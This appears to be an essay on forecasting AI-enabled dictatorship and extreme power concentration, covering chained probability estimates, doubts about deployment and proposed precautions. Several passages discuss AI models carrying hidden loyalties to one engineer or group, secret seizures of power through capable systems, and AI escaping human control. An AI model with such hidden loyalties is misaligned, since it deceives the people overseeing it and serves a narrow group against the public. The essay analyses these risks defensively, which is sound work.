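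*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government account for more than half of the risk. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The 23 per cent combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it remains one pseudonymous author's judgement.

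Some forecasters think such a regime might never end. Amodei warns of a totalitarian state that people could not escape. He doesn't think a balance of power between countries would prevent it, because each government could still turn its AI on its own population, who would have no comparable defense. Truex had worried that China's government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". But dictatorships also end when insiders turn on the ruler, when the ruler dies without an agreed successor, or when another country defeats them. AI would have to prevent all of these, as well as revolution, to make a dictatorship permanent.

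### Why others doubt it

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why the idea is so attractive to rulers. The generals who win wars are also best placed to launch a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal mediocrities and governed badly as a result. He and the security writer Bruce Schneier argue that rulers could use AI to avoid this trade-off, either by watching subordinates more closely, for instance by noticing a change in an official's spending or meetings, or by replacing them.

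As his title suggests, Gunitsky doubts that the dictators will succeed. He retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king kills his ministers and family, then has himself extended into a machine that fills the capital. When the king falls asleep, his own dreams start to plot against him. A ruler who replaces his officials with AI has to trust the AI, and the engineers who maintain it, as much as he once had to trust his generals. An AI with the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could be loyal to one of those engineers as easily as to the ruler.

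Jennifer Pan told Truex that people had once called social media "liberation technology". It helped people organise but didn't bring the democratic change many expected after the Arab Spring. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, points out that AI also already helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. But Molly Roberts, whom Truex also interviewed, compared today's few leading AI models to the handful of television channels people once relied on, which governments found easy to co-opt. Pan thinks anyone who controls such models would have a lot of influence.

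### Breaking a forecast into links

People who agree about most of a story like this can still disagree about the ending, so it helps to split it into claims that each depend on the ones before. These claims resemble the stages from plan to effect, with a claim about capability at the beginning and one about permanence at the end. The probabilities below are invented to show the method and concern one large country by 2050.

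| Link | What would have to happen | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | AI can do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials | 80% |
| A ruler obtains it | One leader or small group controls such AI | 70% |
| Institutions adopt it | The army, the police and the ministries run on it | 50% |
| The ruler uses it | The group orders it to seize power or to hold on to power illegally | 50% |
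| It works | Courts, opponents and other armed forces fail to stop the group | 50% |
| The result lasts | The group or its chosen successors stay in control for 50 years | 40% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 2.8 per cent. Certainty about the capability would raise the total only to 3.5 per cent, because that link was already likely. Certainty that institutions would adopt the technology would double the total to 5.6 per cent. Someone who thinks a short dictatorship is also a disaster can leave out the last link, which gives 7 per cent. So two people who seem to disagree about AI may actually disagree about armies or about what counts as a catastrophe.

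Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if each one is the chance of that link given that all the earlier ones have come true. People often estimate each link on its own, which can go badly wrong when the links have a common cause. Amodei suggests one such cause, which is that whoever is ahead in AI may pull further ahead if each generation helps to build the next. A long lead would make it easier for a group to obtain the technology, push it into institutions, defeat its opponents and stay in power.

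Suppose the capability exists, and it is equally likely that a single group is far ahead in AI or that several rivals are about level.

| Link | One group far ahead | Several rivals level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler obtains it | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Institutions adopt it | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The ruler uses it | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| It works | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The result lasts | 60% | 20% | 40% |
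| All five | 25.5% | 0.1% | 12.8% |

The averages are the same as in the first table, but the chance that all five links hold is now 12.8 per cent, whereas multiplying the averages would give 3.5 per cent. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that the capability exists gives about 10 per cent, more than three times the original answer. The result is higher because each link that holds is evidence that one group is far ahead, which makes the remaining links more likely. If a ruler has obtained the AI and the institutions have adopted it, there is an 89 per cent chance that one group is far ahead, and the chance that the ruler goes on to use it is about 66 per cent rather than 50.

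Success at one link can also make success at a later one less likely. A president who openly fills the army with obedient robots gives judges, generals and neighbouring countries a reason to act while they still can. Anyone can also make a forecast look very unlikely by adding links. Multiplying ten steps at 90 per cent each gives only 35 per cent, even if a single decision would carry a ruler through all ten.

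A chain like this covers one route, and the chances of separate routes add up, which is how nonplus gets to 23 per cent. But that figure also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does as its controllers intend. If there were a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the chance of this kind of takeover would be about 11.5 per cent.

### Doubts about deployment still apply

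The history of social credit is most useful for judging the middle links. An army of drones needs contracts, factories, maintenance and a chain of command, and a ruler has to get each of these from people with their own interests. Chinese agencies held back data from a shared database because sharing it would have reduced their influence. Officers have a much stronger reason to delay a system that would replace them. Even Weber, who expects robots to arrest dissidents, wrote in 2025 that they were not yet doing so.

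Amodei's claim about human reluctance also looks weaker given the evidence from Xinjiang. Hundreds of thousands of officials and police helped carry out the crackdown there, and refusals were too rare to stop it. The need for human enforcers did little to limit what the state could do to an unpopular minority.

The risk that forces will refuse orders may limit a government more when it wants them to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours. Iran's government relied on foreign militias as well as live ammunition in January 2026, which suggests its leaders may not have fully trusted their own men. If so, AI soldiers would matter most in mass uprisings and coups, where a few refusals can decide the outcome, and less in everyday repression, which is the subject of most of the evidence from China.

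Doubts about whether governments will deploy AI effectively don't apply to every forecast, however. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes some routes to power that need only a few people with exclusive access to a very capable system, so slow ministries would offer little protection. Governments can also move fast when they are frightened, as China did with the health code. Carrozza and colleagues argue that ready-made surveillance packages give would-be autocrats a shortcut to control that took China decades to build. Once a facial recognition network is connected to national identity records, it may also be hard to remove, so a leader who wants to abuse it may inherit it from a government that had no such intention.

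### Doubts about capability do not

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, though people who learned that China's social credit system ran on spreadsheets might reasonably suspect that claims about AI are inflated in general. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little.

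The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

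Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to one survey expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The same respondents expected 62 per cent on a test of hacking skills, but the actual score was 82 per cent. This error matters because Amodei's surveillance scenario depends on AI that can break into other people's computers. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he cited his own company's Claude Mythos Preview model as evidence that AI had become a serious threat to computer security.

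According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two. If the same rough rule held over longer periods, that would mean one to six years. His and his peers' record is therefore a reason to take the first link seriously. It is weak evidence about the later links, because knowing how fast models improve doesn't make someone good at judging how generals will act.

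Todd's review also supports the doubts about deployment. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4 per cent most had expected but still a small share. So a reader in late 2026 should expect AI to be able to do more than most people think, and institutions to change more slowly than AI does.

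Progress in mathematics doesn't prove that AI will gain every capability on Amodei's list, either. He thinks AI agents could eventually brainwash many people, perhaps most. Truex's guests disagreed about how worrying the current evidence is. Roberts said there was a lot of evidence that AI is very persuasive, while Pan doubted that the effects found in experiments would persist where many sources compete for people's attention. A dictator could remove those sources, which would weaken Pan's objection in the countries where the question matters most.

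His list of everyone who disagrees with the government could be fairly accurate, because Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about false alarms applies to rare opponents, and disagreement is common. But the list might contain a third of the country, and the ruler would still have to work out which of those people would ever act on their disagreement.

### A secret seizure of power leaves no plan to read

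The State Council published its plan for social credit, so anyone who could read Chinese could check claims about scores against it. People planning a coup don't publish their plans, so there would be no such document to check. Amodei warns that AI could give someone enormous power "very quickly, or in secret", and even most of the staff who built a model wouldn't know about a hidden loyalty in it.

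The lack of reports was decent evidence against a national citizen score, which thousands of local offices would have had to run. It is weaker evidence against a plot that needs ten people and a data centre, because such a plot might leave nothing for outsiders to find. The best evidence would come from inside: records of who used the most capable systems and for what, tests of whether a model treats some people's orders differently, and staff who are willing to talk. Sania and colleagues found that systems under direct executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight, so these records may be missing where they matter most.

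Some steps are hard to hide, though. A government can't build a million armed drones without suppliers, and a leader who wants to use them at home will probably first have to remove the officials who could object. So procurement records and dismissals are still worth watching. They are better evidence about a slow takeover by a head of government than about a fast one by the people who control the best models.

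The other difference is how long we can wait for evidence. Researchers took several years to correct the story about social credit. The delay did harm, but people could still change their minds and their policies afterwards. If a dictatorship were permanent, proof that it worked would come too late for anyone to act on it. For this danger, it would be a mistake to wait for evidence of the last stage, an effect on people, so we have to act on evidence about capability, access and adoption.

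But "permanent" is also a forecast, and it has the least evidence of all the links. No government has yet ruled with AI of the kind Amodei describes. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public protest as digital control has grown. Such a count can rise because the monitors get better at finding protests, and it only covers protest under today's AI, but it does show that one of the world's most heavily watched populations still protests. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that surveillance may add to discontent, because people who know the state is watching them and filtering what they read come to trust the state less.

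### One episode is a thin basis for a rule

The social credit case alone can't show that fears about technology and dictators are generally exaggerated. People talk about it because the mistake was so large and widespread, and nobody has drawn a random sample of such fears to see how often they came true. People made different mistakes in other cases. Many observers overestimated how much social media would weaken dictatorships. Outsiders paid too little attention to Xinjiang while they worried about a score that didn't exist. Forecasters of AI progress were too cautious.

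The mistake about social credit was also a false claim about what already existed, which anyone with access to the documents could refute. Amodei and Davidson and colleagues instead make mostly conditional claims about what could happen if AI became much more capable. The absence of such a system today doesn't refute their claims, and a government's ambition to build one wouldn't confirm them. The modest rule of asking for separate evidence for each link in the argument still applies, and it could make a forecast more alarming as well as less.

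### What each mistake would cost

A missed warning could mean living under a dictatorship with no obvious way out, which is far worse than spending money on precautions nobody needed. This is a good argument for doing something even if the chance is low. A precaution is worth taking when

chance of the disaster × share of that chance it removes × loss from the disaster > cost of the precaution

If the chance of disaster is 3 per cent, a precaution that reduces the risk by a fifth is worthwhile as long as the loss would be at least 167 times the cost of the precaution. If the chance is 10 per cent, 50 times is enough. People who disagree about which probability is right should still agree on any such precaution that costs less than 1/167 of the loss, which probably includes a great many for a disaster this bad.

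The argument goes wrong when someone treats the loss as infinite, because any chance above zero then seems to justify any measure. Some measures could cause what they are meant to prevent. For example, a government that took over its country's AI companies to stop a dictatorship would put the most powerful systems under one leader's control.

False alarms can also do harm beyond wasting money. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he uses the danger of Chinese AI to explain why his company must help the United States develop new weapons, although he concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI. If the alarm about China is exaggerated, it could lead to an arms race that produces the drones he fears. Carrozza and colleagues warn that democracies may stop supporting people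 who speak out in autocracies if they believe that AI has made those governments all-powerful.

Dramatic scenarios can also put off the people who would have to act. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks seizing military power would be much harder than many AI safety advocates suppose. He is writing about AI that escapes human control, but his advice also applies to human plotters. Officials who dismiss talk of a takeover may still accept measures against more immediate dangers, and many of those measures would also help against a takeover.

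### Precautions that make sense either way

The best measures have few downsides, are useful even if nobody ever attempts an AI-enabled coup, and are unlikely to hand the same power to someone else. Several of Amodei's proposals for the United States meet these criteria. He wants to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data from companies for bulk analysis, which current law allows. This would protect people from ordinary police overreach, though some useful leads would be lost. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement. Such a ban would be least disruptive before police forces have bought the equipment and reorganised around it.

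Amodei suggests that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons used abroad, or that developers should train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. Armed forces might lose some speed, but they would have a way to stop a malfunction or an unlawful attack. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. This would be worth having even under an ordinary government, because officials make mistakes and people need to be able to contest them.

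Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with a coup, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. The tests could also catch a model that a foreign spy or a criminal had tampered with. Requiring more than one person to approve sensitive uses and keeping records of those uses would also help prevent more common abuses.

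All of these can fail in the same way as plans. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for oversight that exists but nobody meaningfully enforces. American police searches of licence plate records that give a reason too vague to audit come close to this. A company's promise that its model won't assist a coup is only an announcement. Outsiders should ask who has tested it, whether the rule covers versions the company keeps for itself or sells to the military, and what happened the last time someone tried to get round it.

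Other precautions are worth taking only if a particular forecast is right. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and to use AI to strengthen their own armed forces. His company competes with Chinese developers and provides AI to the American military and intelligence services, so it stands to gain from both policies. He may still be right, and if the main danger is an autocracy taking the lead in AI, these measures address it directly. But nonplus's other main route to concentrated power involves an elected leader and a leading AI company, and giving democratic governments more powerful AI could make that route easier. A government that decides to take the risk should at least pass limits on domestic use before it buys the weapons, because a leader who already has them will have less reason to accept limits.
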